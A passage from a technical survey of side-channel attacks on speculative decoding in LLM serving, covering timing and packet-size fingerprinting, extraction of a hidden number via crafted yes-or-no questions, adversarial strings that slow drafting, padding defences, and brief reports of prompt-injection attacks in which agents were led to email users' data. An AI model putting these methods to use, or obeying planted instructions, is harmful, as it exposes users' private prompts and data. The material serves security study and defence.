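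The same model scored only about 60% on timing in *Whisper Leak*. The two studies posed different tasks, but the contrast suggests that a classifier given raw gaps can miss information that is easy to see after counting the tokens in each group. A low timing score is therefore weak evidence that a service doesn't use speculative decoding.

The number of tokens per packet revealed almost nothing about GPT-4o's text. About 98% of the packets from its API held exactly two tokens, whatever the text said, and almost all the information was in the token lengths. OpenAI may still have been using speculative decoding, since a server that regroups its output into pairs would hide how many tokens each step produced. Zhang and colleagues note that their result contradicts earlier work by Soleimani and colleagues, who recovered topics from such counts about 70% of the time. OpenAI may have changed its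 system between the two studies.

The studies also disagree about padding. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues knew of no company except Cloudflare that padded its API traffic, whereas McDonald and Bar Or date OpenAI's fix to August. The most likely reason is that the *NetEcho* measurements were taken before the fix.

### Newer services

Providers other than DeepSeek also have commercial reasons to use speculation. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that with an acceptance rate of 80%, speculation raises the output of a server running Llama 3 70B by 66% at the same cost per token, and doubles it for Llama 3.1 405B. It concludes that a provider without speculation would struggle to compete on speed or price. Speculation is therefore likely across the industry, but this doesn't show whether a particular company used it for a particular reply.

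The measurements above all date from 2023 to 2025, and the companies have since replaced most of the models. Pouryousef and colleagues published a traffic benchmark in September 2026 with "Cloud LLM Services" in its title, but they tested ten open models on their own hardware. Even with full control of the server, they could not use their plot of packet gaps for different kinds of prompt to separate the time spent generating tokens from the effects of serving them and packing them into packets.

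## Reading a secret through one accepted token

A network observer who only listens can sort conversations into topics recorded in advance. Carlini and Nasr also tested their stronger observer, who can add text to the victim's message but still sees only the packets' arrival times. If this observer adds the right question, the delay before the second token reveals part of a number hidden in the prompt.

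### The first two tokens

In the test, each prompt contained a secret number between 1 and 1,000 and an instruction not to reveal it. The attacker added a yes-or-no question, such as whether the number begins with 7. The drafter, a small model, proposed five tokens per step. The attack needs a question that the drafter always answers with "No" and the target model answers correctly.

Suppose one run of the small model takes 4 milliseconds and one run of the target model takes 20. Each step then lasts 40 milliseconds, with 20 spent drafting five tokens and 20 spent checking them. The times below exclude the time spent reading the prompt.

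| Secret number | Small model drafts | Target model wants | First token arrives | Second token arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | No | No | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 731 | No | Yes | 40 ms | 80 ms |

The first token takes equally long in both cases, because the server can't release anything until the target model has checked the draft. If the number is 412, the server accepts "No", and the same step yields at least one more token. If it is 731, the server rejects "No", sends "Yes" instead and throws away the rest of the draft. The second token then takes another full step, and the attacker can tell from the delay that the number begins with 7.

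If the server sends each step's tokens in one packet, the attacker could get the same answer from the size of the first packet, which would hold two or more tokens for 412 and one for 731.

### Why harder wording works

The delay shows only whether the two models agreed. If the small model also answers correctly, the server accepts the first token whatever the secret is, and the attacker learns nothing. This usually happened with the plainest version of the question, and the attack succeeded 56.2% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

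Carlini and Nasr automated the search for a better question. They had GPT-4o rephrase it, scored each version by how well it separated the two models, kept the ten best and repeated this for ten rounds. The best version succeeded 97.2% of the time. The successful versions were less direct. The small model could not follow them and answered "No" every time, while the target model was still right about 97% of the time, so the remaining errors were mostly the target model's. A question that confused both models would be as useless as an easy one, because the models would agree.

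The target model in this test had 7 billion parameters. The paper gives the drafter's size as 1.5 billion in its table of questions and 2 billion in its text. With a 70-billion-parameter target and a 7-billion-parameter drafter, the search reached 99.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model answered reliably in the first pairing but was the weak one in the second, so the attack depends more on the difference between the two models than on the drafter being especially poor.

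The search took 91 calls to GPT-4o, costing about $0.20, and less than an hour on one graphics processor to test 910 candidate wordings.

A success rate of 97.2% applies to one yes-or-no question, but an attacker may have to ask nine, one for each possible first digit. If the errors are independent, all nine answers will be right about 77% of the time, or 94% if the success rate is 99.3%. Repeating the questions in different words would improve these odds.

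Carlini and Nasr mention phone and credit card numbers as possible targets, but they report success rates only for the first digit of numbers up to 1,000. They propose repeating the procedure for each later digit and acknowledge that it sometimes fails on individual digits. They also appear to have scored the questions by querying the two models directly, so the percentages probably don't account for network delays or other customers' requests.

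### Picking one prompt out of a thousand

An attacker doesn't need a clever question if the secret comes from a known list. Carlini and Nasr took 1,000 questions from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions for chat models, and wrote 100 short additions, such as a request to explain the answer to a five-year-old or to talk like a pirate. They sent all 100,000 combinations and recorded the time between packets for the first 100 tokens of each reply.

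For each addition, the attacker trains a classifier to guess the question from the timing. The attacker then makes the victim's device send the same unknown question with each addition in turn, and combines the classifiers' guesses. This identified the right question every time on all five fast-generation methods that Carlini and Nasr had tested for passive topic detection. Without network delay, 20 additions were enough.

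Combining replies works so well because each one has to contribute very little information. Singling out one question in 1,000 takes about ten bits, the equivalent of ten perfect yes-or-no answers. With 100 replies, each needs to contribute only about a tenth of a bit on average.

The preparation grows with the number of candidates, however. Carlini and Nasr suggest using the digit questions to narrow a long number to a few thousand candidates, then finishing with this method. At 100 additions per candidate, the attacker would have to record several hundred thousand replies for one secret before the operator changes the server and makes the recordings out of date.

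### The gradient search that failed

Carlini and Nasr expected an attacker with full access to both models to do better. They used GCG, which builds a string of tokens by swapping one at a time. It chooses each swap using gradients, which estimate how the change would affect a score. Response time has no usable gradient, so they used the difference between the probabilities that the target model and the small model give to the answer token as the score instead.

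When the victim's prompt came from a small known set, the search found a working string in under half an hour. For the secret numbers, it found no string that worked reliably across the many possible prompts. This is weak evidence that such strings are hard to find and no evidence that they don't exist, because the rephrased questions already worked and Carlini and Nasr attribute the failure to the search method.

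### Who can write into a prompt but not read the reply

Carlini and Nasr consider a company whose app runs on another firm's model. The company writes the template around the user's question and can make the user's device send many requests, but the question stays private on the device. Carlini and Nasr compare this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries to a database and infers its contents from side effects such as delays.

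Few attackers would be in exactly this position. A company that passes requests through its own servers can read them. If its software runs on the user's device, it could usually program that software to send the private text back. Timing would help only if something, such as an outside audit of the app, blocked both routes.

Outsiders' text also reaches private prompts through AI agents, which read web pages, emails and documents on a user's behalf. An attacker can hide instructions in that material, a technique known as prompt injection. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested this on a simulated bank, with planted text that told the agent to email the customer's details to the attacker. Models tended not to hand over a password alone, but most complied more often when the text asked for one other detail as well.

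The news report *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* describes a similar attack on a real product, in which Grok leaked users' chats. In *Silent Egress* (2026), agents leaked data through their tool calls, so checking the written reply would not catch the leak.

The timing attack matters mainly where an operator has blocked easier ways to send the data out, such as email. The attacker must both add text to the victim's request and watch the victim's traffic. Someone who runs a malicious web page normally can't watch the traffic, and an internet provider can't add text to an encrypted request.

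An attacker who can do both has a simpler option. The added text could ask for a long reply if the number begins with 7 and a short one otherwise. The packet count would then reveal whether it does, even on a server that doesn't use speculation, and sending tokens at a constant rate would not hide the count.

Models can also reveal a secret by refusing. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), researchers asked Xiaomi's MiMo model to repeat a list of three-character strings. It often refused when the list contained a fragment of the secret code in its instructions, and complied when the list did not. A DeepSeek model behaved the same way, but a Gemini model did not. The researchers could read the replies, but a refusal and a repeated list would probably look different in encrypted traffic too.

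The capability gap would still help an attacker if replies had a fixed length, but it may be harder to exploit on current systems. Carlini and Nasr tested it only with a separate small draft model. EAGLE-3 and MTP draft from the target model's internal state, which may already reflect the right answer. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the revealing token would come in the middle of the reply. The same problem arises if a server takes the first token from the run that reads the prompt and starts drafting only afterwards.

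### Prompts that make the drafts fail

In 2026, three groups published attacks that add text to make the target model reject as many draft tokens as possible. The attacks are meant to slow the service down and raise its costs. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, distinguish such attacks from timing leaks, because an observer can exploit a timing leak without creating extra work. The attacks are still relevant to secrecy because they show how much an outsider's text can change the acceptance rate.

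All three append a short string, usually gibberish. They find it with a gradient search similar to GCG, using full access to the target model. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Mistletoe*, optimise a separate 20-token string for every prompt. Wang and colleagues use one five-token string for all prompts. Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, give the least control to the attacker, who can change only the document an application inserts into its prompt, such as a news article to summarise. One 20-token string must also work on documents it was not optimised for.

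| Attack | Target model and drafter | Task | Tokens per step before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Vicuna 13B, EAGLE-3 | Maths | 5.95 | 2.79 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B, 0.5B model | Maths | 6.03 | 3.68 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, EAGLE-3 | Maths | 3.93 | 0.91 |
| Jones and colleagues | Vicuna 13B, EAGLE-3 | Maths | 5.93 | 4.60 |
| Jones and colleagues | Vicuna 13B, EAGLE-3 | News summaries | 5.68 | 1.77 |

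Wang and colleagues count only accepted draft tokens, so their figure can fall below one. The other two groups also count the token that the target model adds in every step.

The table shows some of the largest effects. Across all their drafters, Sun and colleagues cut tokens per step by an average of 27% to 29%, depending on the task. They also report that their attack cut the speed-up from speculation by about half, but those figures are less reliable. Without an attack, they measured a 3.26-fold speed-up for Medusa on a test where each step yielded only 2.48 tokens. A step takes at least as long as one run of the target model, so the speed-up should not exceed the number of tokens per step. Perhaps the ordinary decoding they compared it with ran on slower code.

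The attacks are also less stealthy than described. Sun and colleagues say that theirs preserves the quality of the reply, but in their test of EAGLE-3 on maths problems, perplexity rose from 2.5 to 49.2. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is for a language model. Wang and colleagues' string raised the average time per maths answer from 26 to 42 seconds and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 82.1% to 80.2%. On programming tasks, the same string reduced the share of correct programs from 82.9% to 68.3%.

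Jones and colleagues found that their attack strings slow generation largely by pushing the target model into text that the drafter predicts badly. Their stronger attack cut tokens per step by an average of 43% on news summaries, 19% on maths and 10% on code, and a standard score for summary quality fell by nearly half. When the search for strings penalised changes to the target model's output, most versions of the attack lost between 66% and 95% of their effect.

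They also tested the other two groups' scoring rules in their own, more restrictive set-up. Without an attack, a step yielded an average of 3.70 tokens across three drafters on maths problems. The rule from Sun and colleagues reduced this to 3.56, and the one from Wang and colleagues reduced it to 3.42. Their own two rules reduced it to 3.09 and 2.90. An attacker who can place text only inside a document therefore has much less influence than the first rows of the table suggest. The strings also depend on the target model, since the stronger attack kept only 12% to 43% of its effect when Jones and colleagues moved its strings between the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna.

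These strings lower acceptance whatever the rest of the prompt contains, so an observer learns nothing about a secret from the slowdown. They can read a secret only if the added text causes drafts to be rejected for some secrets and accepted for others, as the rephrased questions did. None of the three groups looked for strings that do this.

However, the timing leak could help the attacks on cost. All three attacks need a copy of the target model, which rules out most commercial services. Jones and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead infer acceptance from the timing of streamed replies and tune a string against a live service, but they have not tested this.

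## Identifying medical questions from packet sizes

Packet sizes give an eavesdropper a steadier signal than the gaps between packets, because network delays don't change sizes. Wei and colleagues used sizes to identify which of 50 medical questions a patient had asked, a much finer distinction than the one Carlini and Nasr drew between medicine and programming. The study was first posted in November 2024 as *Privacy Risks of Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* and has been revised several times since. Wei and colleagues ran the tests described here on local graphics processors.

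### The fifty questions

In this scenario, an operator restricts a medical chatbot to a set list of questions. A network observer who knows the list fingerprints every question in advance by recording the size of each packet in the replies.

The 50 questions probably don't come from real exchanges between people and language models, although Wei and colleagues describe them that way. They come from a published dataset that Han, Adams and colleagues built in *MedAlpaca* (2023). The only part of it with questions worded like these, such as "What to expect if I have Measles (Outlook/Prognosis)?", comes from WikiDoc, a medical reference site whose patient pages use questions as section headings.

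All 50 questions follow one of six templates. Fourteen ask when to seek urgent medical care for a condition, such as liver spots. Each question names a different condition, so an observer who identifies the question also learns the condition. Real patients would write more varied messages, with details about themselves that the observer could not have recorded beforehand.

### How BiLD drafts

Wei and colleagues tested one system from each of the three families of drafter.

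| System | Where the guesses come from | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| BiLD | TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
| Lookahead decoding | Phrases cached during generation | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters |
| REST | A datastore of 120,000 ShareGPT conversations | Vicuna, 7 billion parameters |

BiLD, short for Big Little Decoder, differs from the method of Leviathan and colleagues partly in how it sets the length of each draft. *Speculative Decoding with Big Little Decoder* (2023) explains that the small model keeps writing as long as the probability of its top choice stays above a set threshold. When the probability drops below the threshold, the large model takes over, checks the whole draft in a single run and writes the next token.

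BiLD also differs in how it checks the draft. It rejects a token if the large model gives it a probability below a fixed cut-off, with no random draw. The large model then replaces that token, and the server throws away the rest of the draft.

Suppose the small model stops and lets the large model check its tokens when its confidence falls below 50%, and the large model rejects any token to which it gives a probability under 5%. The small model writes three tokens with confidence 90%, 80% and 70%, then stops because its best guess for the fourth has a confidence of only 40%. If the large model accepts all three, it adds a fourth and the step yields four tokens. If it gives the second token a probability of only 2%, it keeps the first, replaces the second and discards the third, so the step yields two.

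BiLD's fixed cut-off lets through some tokens that the target model would rarely have chosen, so BiLD doesn't reproduce that model's probabilities exactly. Its designers measured a speed-up of 1.85 times with no loss of quality on a summarisation test, and 2.12 times with a loss of about one point on the quality score.

BiLD's draft length varies, and its steps take longer when the small model is confident and drafts more tokens. An observer would therefore get information from the time between packets as well as from the token counts. Wei and colleagues use BiLD to represent all drafting with a small model, but results from it may not carry over exactly to servers with fixed-length drafts.

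### Why a trace works as a fingerprint

Fingerprinting works only if the same prompt gives similar traces each time and different prompts give different ones. Wei and colleagues checked this with cosine similarity, which treats each trace as a list of numbers and equals 1 when one list is an exact multiple of the other. Traces of the same prompt scored between 0.9 and 1, and traces of different prompts scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

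Two unrelated traces from different prompts can score 0.8. Every step yields at least one token, so all the numbers are positive and any two traces point in roughly the same direction. For two long, unrelated traces with the same statistics, the expected score is the square of the mean divided by the mean of the squares. With drafts of four tokens and an acceptance rate of 0.8, that is 3.36² / 13.9, or about 0.81. With an acceptance rate of 0.3, it is 0.78. The scores of 0.9 and above therefore show a real resemblance, while the others are about what chance would produce, or lower.

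The observer has to use packet sizes in place of token counts, which works because of the 0.747 correlation mentioned earlier.

To match traces to questions, Wei and colleagues recorded each question between 5 and 30 times and trained a random forest of 150 decision trees on the packet sizes. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a trace, such as whether the twelfth packet was larger than nine bytes, and the forest combines the trees' predictions by vote. They tested the forest on 250 new traces, made by running each question five more times.

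They also tried two other classifiers. A Gaussian mixture model, the kind Carlini and Nasr had used with near-perfect results, scored 13% to 54% on lookahead decoding, compared with 61% to 92% for the random forest. A convolutional neural network did worse, at 10% to 22%, probably because even 1,500 recordings are too few to train one.

### Four tests

In the easiest test, the observer had recorded the exact questions the patients asked. In a variant, all 50 questions took the form "What are the symptoms of" followed by a condition. In one harder test, ChatGPT reworded the patients' questions, so the observer had recordings only of the original wording. In another, the observer had recorded questions about a separate list of 50 common diseases.

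The table gives accuracy at the lowest and highest temperature that Wei and colleagues report for each test.

| Test | Temperature | Guessing | BiLD | Lookahead | REST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact questions | 0.3 | 2% | 74.4% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Exact questions | 1.0 | 2% | 34.8% | 61.2% | 99.6% |
| Questions of identical form | 0.3 | 2% | 95.2% | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Questions of identical form | 1.0 | 2% | 63.6% | 60.4% | 100% |
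| Reworded questions | 0.3 | 2% | 17.2% | 16.8% | 35.2% |
| Reworded questions | 1.0 | 2% | 16.4% | 19.6% | 43.2% |
| Other diseases | 0.3 | 6% | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| Other diseases | 0.8 | 6% | 24% | 23% | 36% |

When the observer knows the exact questions, the attack works well on all three systems. A higher temperature lowers its scores on BiLD and lookahead decoding but hardly changes them on REST. The three systems have different target models, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in their scores comes from the drafters.

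Asking every question in the same form did not prevent the attack. With BiLD, it made the attack more accurate by at least about 20 percentage points at every temperature. Wei and colleagues conclude that the form of the question doesn't matter as long as the replies differ. The BiLD result suggests that the form can matter, perhaps because replies that list symptoms vary less from one run to the next, but Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

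The recordings take little time to make. At temperature 0.8, the observer needed 19 recordings of each question on BiLD, 9 on lookahead decoding and 4 on REST to get within a tenth of the full accuracy. For BiLD, that comes to 950 replies, which would take less than three hours at ten seconds each.

Wei and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 ChatGPT-written questions about health, car and home insurance. At temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, its accuracy was 97.2% to 100% against REST and 37.6% to 91.6% against BiLD, similar to the medical results or slightly better. Accuracy against lookahead decoding was much worse, at 17.2% to 59.2%, so a figure measured on one subject may not hold for another.

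### When the wording changes

Rewording the questions cut accuracy to between 13% and 43%, depending on the system and the temperature. Some rewordings would naturally lead to a different reply. For example, a question about when to seek urgent care for a wart became "When should a wart be looked at by a doctor?", which invites advice about an ordinary appointment.

The classifier probably makes the problem worse because it compares packets by position. If the new wording makes the model add a sentence at the start, every later packet is out of place. Merged packets had the same effect on Carlini and Nasr's first attempt with Claude 3. A classifier that can match shifted sequences might recover some of the lost accuracy.

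Wei and colleagues report that accuracy rises moderately with temperature in this test. They suggest that the classifier overfits at low temperatures because the traces are too alike. The evidence for a rise is weak. Between temperatures 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy rose by 8 points on REST and 3 on lookahead decoding, but fell by 1 on BiLD. With 250 test traces, chance can move a score by two or three points, and those traces come from only 50 rewordings.

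The test with other diseases uses a looser measure of success because the observer's classifier can only output diseases from its own list. Wei and colleagues count an answer as correct if GPT-4o judges that the predicted disease and the patient's real one share symptoms. Random answers would be correct 6% of the time. Three or four diseases on the observer's list each share symptoms with five or six of the patients' conditions, so always choosing one of those would be correct 10% to 12% of the time. The attack is correct 23% to 36% of the time, well above both baselines.

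However, the two lists overlap. Both contain the same question about the symptoms of the common cold, word for word. Nine of the 50 patient questions concern a condition that the observer's list covers under the same or a very similar name, such as stroke, depression, ringworm and heart failure. An observer who recognised all nine every time and guessed the rest would score about 23%, close to the results for BiLD and lookahead decoding. This is an upper limit on the overlap's effect, because only four of the nine ask about symptoms, as the observer's recordings do. Still, the test is weaker evidence about diseases the observer has never recorded than its name suggests.

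### Text length and token count

A packet's size depends on the number of tokens in it and their length in characters, but the acceptance of drafted tokens affects only the number. As McDonald and Bar Or note, Weiss and colleagues had already shown that an eavesdropper can work out token lengths from packet sizes.

To separate the two signals, Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same size, so that a packet's size depended only on the number of tokens in it. They then ran the attack again.

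| System | Questions | Full packet size, temperature 0.3 | Token count only, temperature 0.3 | Token count only, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLD | Exact | 74.4% | 67.6% | 22.8% |
| BiLD | Identical form | 95.2% | 82.4% | 33.2% |
| Lookahead | Exact | 91.6% | 51.6% | 22.8% |
| Lookahead | Identical form | 90.8% | 41.2% | 11.2% |
| REST | Exact | 100% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| REST | Identical form | 99.6% | 25.6% | 10.0% |

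At temperature 0.3, accuracy fell to about 40% to 50% for lookahead decoding. Wei and colleagues report about 80% for BiLD in both tests, but their results are 82.4% for questions of identical form and 67.6% for the exact questions. These are the study's best measurements of how much acceptance itself leaks. An observer whose only information about the text was how many tokens each step yielded could still pick the right question out of 50 about half the time or more on two of the three systems.

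REST's near-perfect scores depended mostly on the length of the text. With token counts alone, it was less accurate than the other two systems but still far better than guessing.

Either signal alone might be enough to identify some of the questions. So although accuracy on lookahead decoding fell 40 points without token lengths, lengths alone would not necessarily have reached 40%. Wei and colleagues would have had to test lengths separately to measure their accuracy.

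At temperature 1.0, token counts identified the exact question 8% to 23% of the time. For reworded questions, accuracy was only 3% to 11% across all systems and temperatures. The lowest score was 8 correct answers out of 250, when guessing would average 5. An observer can therefore learn a lot from acceptance alone about a reply they have recorded almost word for word, but very little about one that is worded differently.

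In 2025, some providers padded packets on their chat websites but not in their APIs. Zhang and colleagues explain that an API packet often holds several tokens, which hides the length of each one and defeats attacks that rely on it. Wei and colleagues' results show that the total size of such packets can still be enough to recognise a reply. Zhang and colleagues' vLLM server also leaked through token counts alone.

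### Padding and grouping

Wei and colleagues also tested defences, using 20 recordings per question at temperature 0.8. Their results help show where in the trace the signal lies.

Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced the attack's accuracy to between 2% and 4%, and the researchers conclude that padding closes the leak completely. For BiLD and REST, accuracy was exactly 2% in every test, which is what a classifier gets if it names the same question every time. The attack evidently didn't use the number of packets, which padding doesn't hide. An observer who counted packets could still tell a short reply from a long one, and on a server that uses speculative decoding, the count also depends on how many draft tokens the server accepts.

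They estimate that this defence increases traffic about 230-fold. That figure compares the padded packets with the text alone, which averaged about 4.5 bytes per packet. Real packets also carry formatting. If each had 150 bytes of it, as with Claude 3, padding to 1,024 bytes would increase traffic about sevenfold.

Adding a random number of bytes to each packet costs less. The table shows the effect on the exact questions.

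| Random padding per packet | BiLD | Lookahead | REST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 65.6% | 100% |
| Up to 6 bytes | 26.8% | 25.6% | 90.4% |
| Up to 24 bytes | 5.2% | 8.4% | 48.0% |
| Up to 48 bytes | 4.8% | 3.6% | 27.2% |

Padding packets by at most six bytes, about the length of a short word, cut the attack's accuracy on lookahead decoding by more than half. The attack on BiLD and lookahead decoding must therefore have relied on small differences in packet size, often no larger than a single token.

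REST leaked less. Padding of up to 48 bytes adds 24 bytes on average and made REST's packets 8.2 times as large, so they must have held about 3.3 bytes of text before padding, or roughly one short token. Most of REST's steps therefore probably yielded a single token, which would explain why its token counts leaked so little.

A server can also send the output of several steps together. With five steps in each packet, accuracy on the exact questions was still 30% for BiLD, 40% for lookahead decoding and 89.2% for REST. With 20 steps, it fell to 11.2%, 10.8% and 52%. At 40 milliseconds a step, the reader would then see new text every 0.8 seconds, which is noticeable but may be acceptable for a chatbot.

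The total packet size over 20 steps still shows how much text the server produced in that time. An observer would get only ten such totals from a 200-step reply, but with REST those might be enough to identify the question half of the time.

### How much a list of fifty proves

All of these scores apply only when the patient's question is on a list the observer knows. Researchers who identify websites from encrypted traffic have dealt with the same problem for years and call it the closed-world setting. *RegulaTor* (2020), which proposes a defence against such attacks, uses closed-world tests to compare methods, but not as strong evidence of real-world usefulness.

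Accuracy would probably be lower on a longer list of questions. When Wei and colleagues increased the list from 5 to 50 questions at temperature 0.8, accuracy fell from 92% to 68% for lookahead decoding but stayed close to 100% for REST. For BiLD, it varied between 40% and 60% without a clear trend. The scores for the shortest lists are rough because five questions give only 25 test traces. Wei and colleagues call the attack relatively robust to list size, which describes REST much better than lookahead decoding. They did not test more than 50 questions.

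A general assistant also receives many questions that aren't on the observer's list. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) argues that an attack's usefulness depends on the ratio of ordinary visits to sensitive ones, and proposes a measure of precision that includes this ratio. The random forest always picks a question from the list, so if 99 out of 100 questions to an assistant aren't on the list, at least 99% of its answers are wrong. An observer could ignore answers below a set level of confidence, but Wei and colleagues don't report how well that would work. McDonald and Bar Or did include thousands of unrelated questions in their tests, but they tried to detect a single topic, not an exact question.

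The closed list is realistic for some services, such as a hospital chatbot that might offer patients a menu of buttons that each send a fixed question. The observer could then record the packet sizes for every possible question in advance, and the results for exact questions would apply. If patients type freely, the results for reworded questions are a better guide, even when the chatbot covers only 50 topics.

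### Fingerprints from 2020

An earlier attack didn't need a list of candidates because it used far more text. *De-Anonymizing Text by Fingerprinting Language Generation* (Sun, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2020) studied auto-completion software that suggests the next word as the user types. The software used nucleus sampling, which draws each suggestion from a set of the most likely words, called the nucleus, whose combined probability is at most a chosen limit, here 90%. The nucleus is small when the next word is obvious and can contain thousands of words when it isn't.

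The sequence of nucleus sizes, one for each word, can identify a text. Like the number of accepted tokens, the nucleus size depends on how predictable the word is, but it can take thousands of values, while a step with a four-token draft has only five possible outcomes. For texts of 2,700 words whose nucleus sizes varied enough, the sequences differed so much that a match almost certainly meant the same text, no matter what other texts might exist.

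To measure the sizes, the attacker needed a program running on the victim's computer. The program monitored the processor's cache to estimate how many times a loop ran, which depended on the size of the nucleus. The attacker later calculated the expected sequence of sizes for posts on an anonymous forum and looked for a match. In a test with posts from the Silk Road forum, where users discussed an illegal online market, 18 of 41 frequent posters had sequences that varied enough for the attack to work, and it would have identified all 18 without a false match.

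This attacker had an advantage over someone watching a chatbot, because the victim had typed a fixed text and then published it. The attacker could run the same language model on that text and get the same sizes. A chatbot's reply is never published, and the model may word it differently each time, so the observer has to record the packet sizes for likely prompts and hope that the reply to the patient resembles one of the recordings.

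With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and drafts of four tokens, the outcome of each step carries about two bits, if steps are independent. Choosing one question out of 50 takes fewer than six bits, and a reply of 300 tokens has about 90 steps, so the number of steps isn't the main obstacle. If each prompt always produced the same trace, an observer could tell apart far more than 50 prompts, but only those whose traces they had already recorded.

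Sun and colleagues also showed that the older leak was easy to close. They rewrote the loop so that it always ran the same number of times, which barely affected the overall speed of auto-completion. The leak in speculative decoding has no fix with so little slowdown, because the speed-up comes from the uneven number of tokens per step.

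## An attack on EAGLE speculation over the internet

Wei and colleagues also ran their medical-question attack on a server more than 1,500 miles from the client. The server ran vLLM with EAGLE, a drafter that many serving systems support. Their earlier tests used research prototypes of BiLD, lookahead decoding and REST on local machines, so this test comes closer to what an eavesdropper would face in practice.

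### How EAGLE guesses

Just before a language model chooses a token, it computes a long list of numbers called a feature. Its output layer converts the feature into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *EAGLE* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that features follow a more regular pattern than tokens, so a small drafter can predict the next feature more easily than the next token.

Suppose the target model has processed "How can" and produced "I". It has features for "How" and "can" but none for "I", because it hasn't processed that word. The drafter takes the existing features and the new word and predicts the missing feature. The target model's output layer turns this prediction into probabilities, and the server draws a draft token from them, perhaps "help". The drafter then repeats the process for the next token, using its predicted feature as if the target model had computed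 it.

The drafter needs the new word because the target model draws its words at random. The same feature can lead to "am" or "always", and the sentence continues differently after each. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a drafter that used only tokens made generation 1.5 times faster. Using features raised this to 1.9 times, and adding the newly drawn word raised it to 2.8 times.

EAGLE's drafter has just under 1 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter target model, and training it takes one or two days on four graphics processors. It can draft a tree of alternatives, as SpecInfer does with several small models. In one example, three runs of the drafter produce a tree of ten tokens. An observer sees only the branch the target model accepts.

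The number of tokens per step still depends on the text. With Llama 2 7B at temperature 0, a step yielded on average 4.24 tokens on programming tasks and 3.71 on general instructions. At temperature 1, the averages were 3.79 and 3.33.

### Later versions and current support

The original EAGLE used the same tree everywhere, which wastes work when the next word is obvious. *EAGLE-2* (2024) uses the drafter's confidence in each token to decide where to extend the tree, because that confidence is a good predictor of whether the target model will accept the token. The drafter and the acceptance rule stayed the same.

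Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EAGLE-3*, dropped feature prediction. They had found that the original drafter gained little from more training data because it had to reproduce the target model's features, although only the tokens matter. The new drafter predicts tokens directly and takes its input from low, middle and high layers of the target model. Its training also includes its own earlier outputs as input, so that its later guesses in a draft are more accurate. EAGLE-3 was about 1.4 times faster than EAGLE-2 and up to 6.5 times faster than ordinary decoding.

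The latest version, EAGLE 3.1, addresses drafters that perform worse in service than in tests. According to vLLM's *EAGLE 3.1* (2026), performance often drops when the input is long or the operator uses an unfamiliar system prompt or chat format. The further ahead the drafter guesses, the more it attends to its own guesses instead of the original text. EAGLE 3.1 rescales the numbers that pass through the drafter to prevent this, and on long inputs its accepted runs are up to twice as long as EAGLE-3's. More consistent acceptance might also make a recording from one set-up more useful for attacking another, but this is untested.

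vLLM has supported the original EAGLE and EAGLE-3 since version 0.8.5, as Red Hat (2025) reports, and its developers scheduled EAGLE 3.1 for version 0.22.0. SGLang supports EAGLE-2 and EAGLE-3. Modular's documentation lists EAGLE and EAGLE-3 for its MAX server, and NVIDIA's Dynamo supports EAGLE-3 through vLLM and SGLang.

The operator's settings limit what a step can reveal. According to SGLang's documentation, the server by default drafts five tokens deep for Llama models and three for many others, so a step yields at most six or four tokens, respectively. vLLM's *EAGLE Draft Models* gives an example with two draft tokens, so each step has only three possible outcomes. That example uses Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model Wei and colleagues attacked.

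### The remote test

The server ran on a rented A100 graphics processor in the cloud, and the client was on a university network. Wei and colleagues captured the encrypted packets between them with Wireshark, a standard program for recording network traffic. They used the same 50 medical questions as before and trained the random forest on 30 recordings of each.

They used the vLLM server they had altered to send each token in its own packet. They set the 55-millisecond window for merging packets back into steps based on the network delays they saw. For comparison, they gave a second random forest the gaps between packets, the signal that Carlini and Nasr had used.

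| Signal | Server load | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.6 | Temp. 0.8 | Temp. 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes | None | 77.6% | 65.6% | 44.8% | 24.0% |
| Packet sizes | Heavy, simulated | 77.6% | 65.6% | 44.8% | 24.0% |
| Gaps | None | 14.4% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Gaps | Heavy, simulated | 6.4% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

At temperature 0.3, the attack identified more than three questions in four from packet sizes, while guessing would be right 2% of the time. This was about the same as against BiLD on a local machine, so the distance evidently did not destroy the signal. Temperature mattered far more than distance. At 0.8, the setting in vLLM's own example, the attack identified fewer than half of the questions, and at 1.0 about one in four.

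Wei and colleagues write in their conclusion that the attacks are over 90% accurate on both local models and remote vLLM servers, but their best remote result is 77.6%. For the remote server, they report only the easiest case, in which the observer has recorded the patient's exact question. On the other systems, accuracy fell sharply when the patient used different words.

### Packet sizes against timing

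The gap between 77.6% and 14.4% looks like a clear win for packet sizes, but the comparison is less even than it seems.

Changing the server helped the timing attack. An unmodified vLLM server sends the tokens of a step together, and steps with a fixed draft length take about equally long, so the gaps between its packets would reveal very little about the text. The modified server sends tokens separately, which creates the mix of short and long gaps that a timing attack needs.

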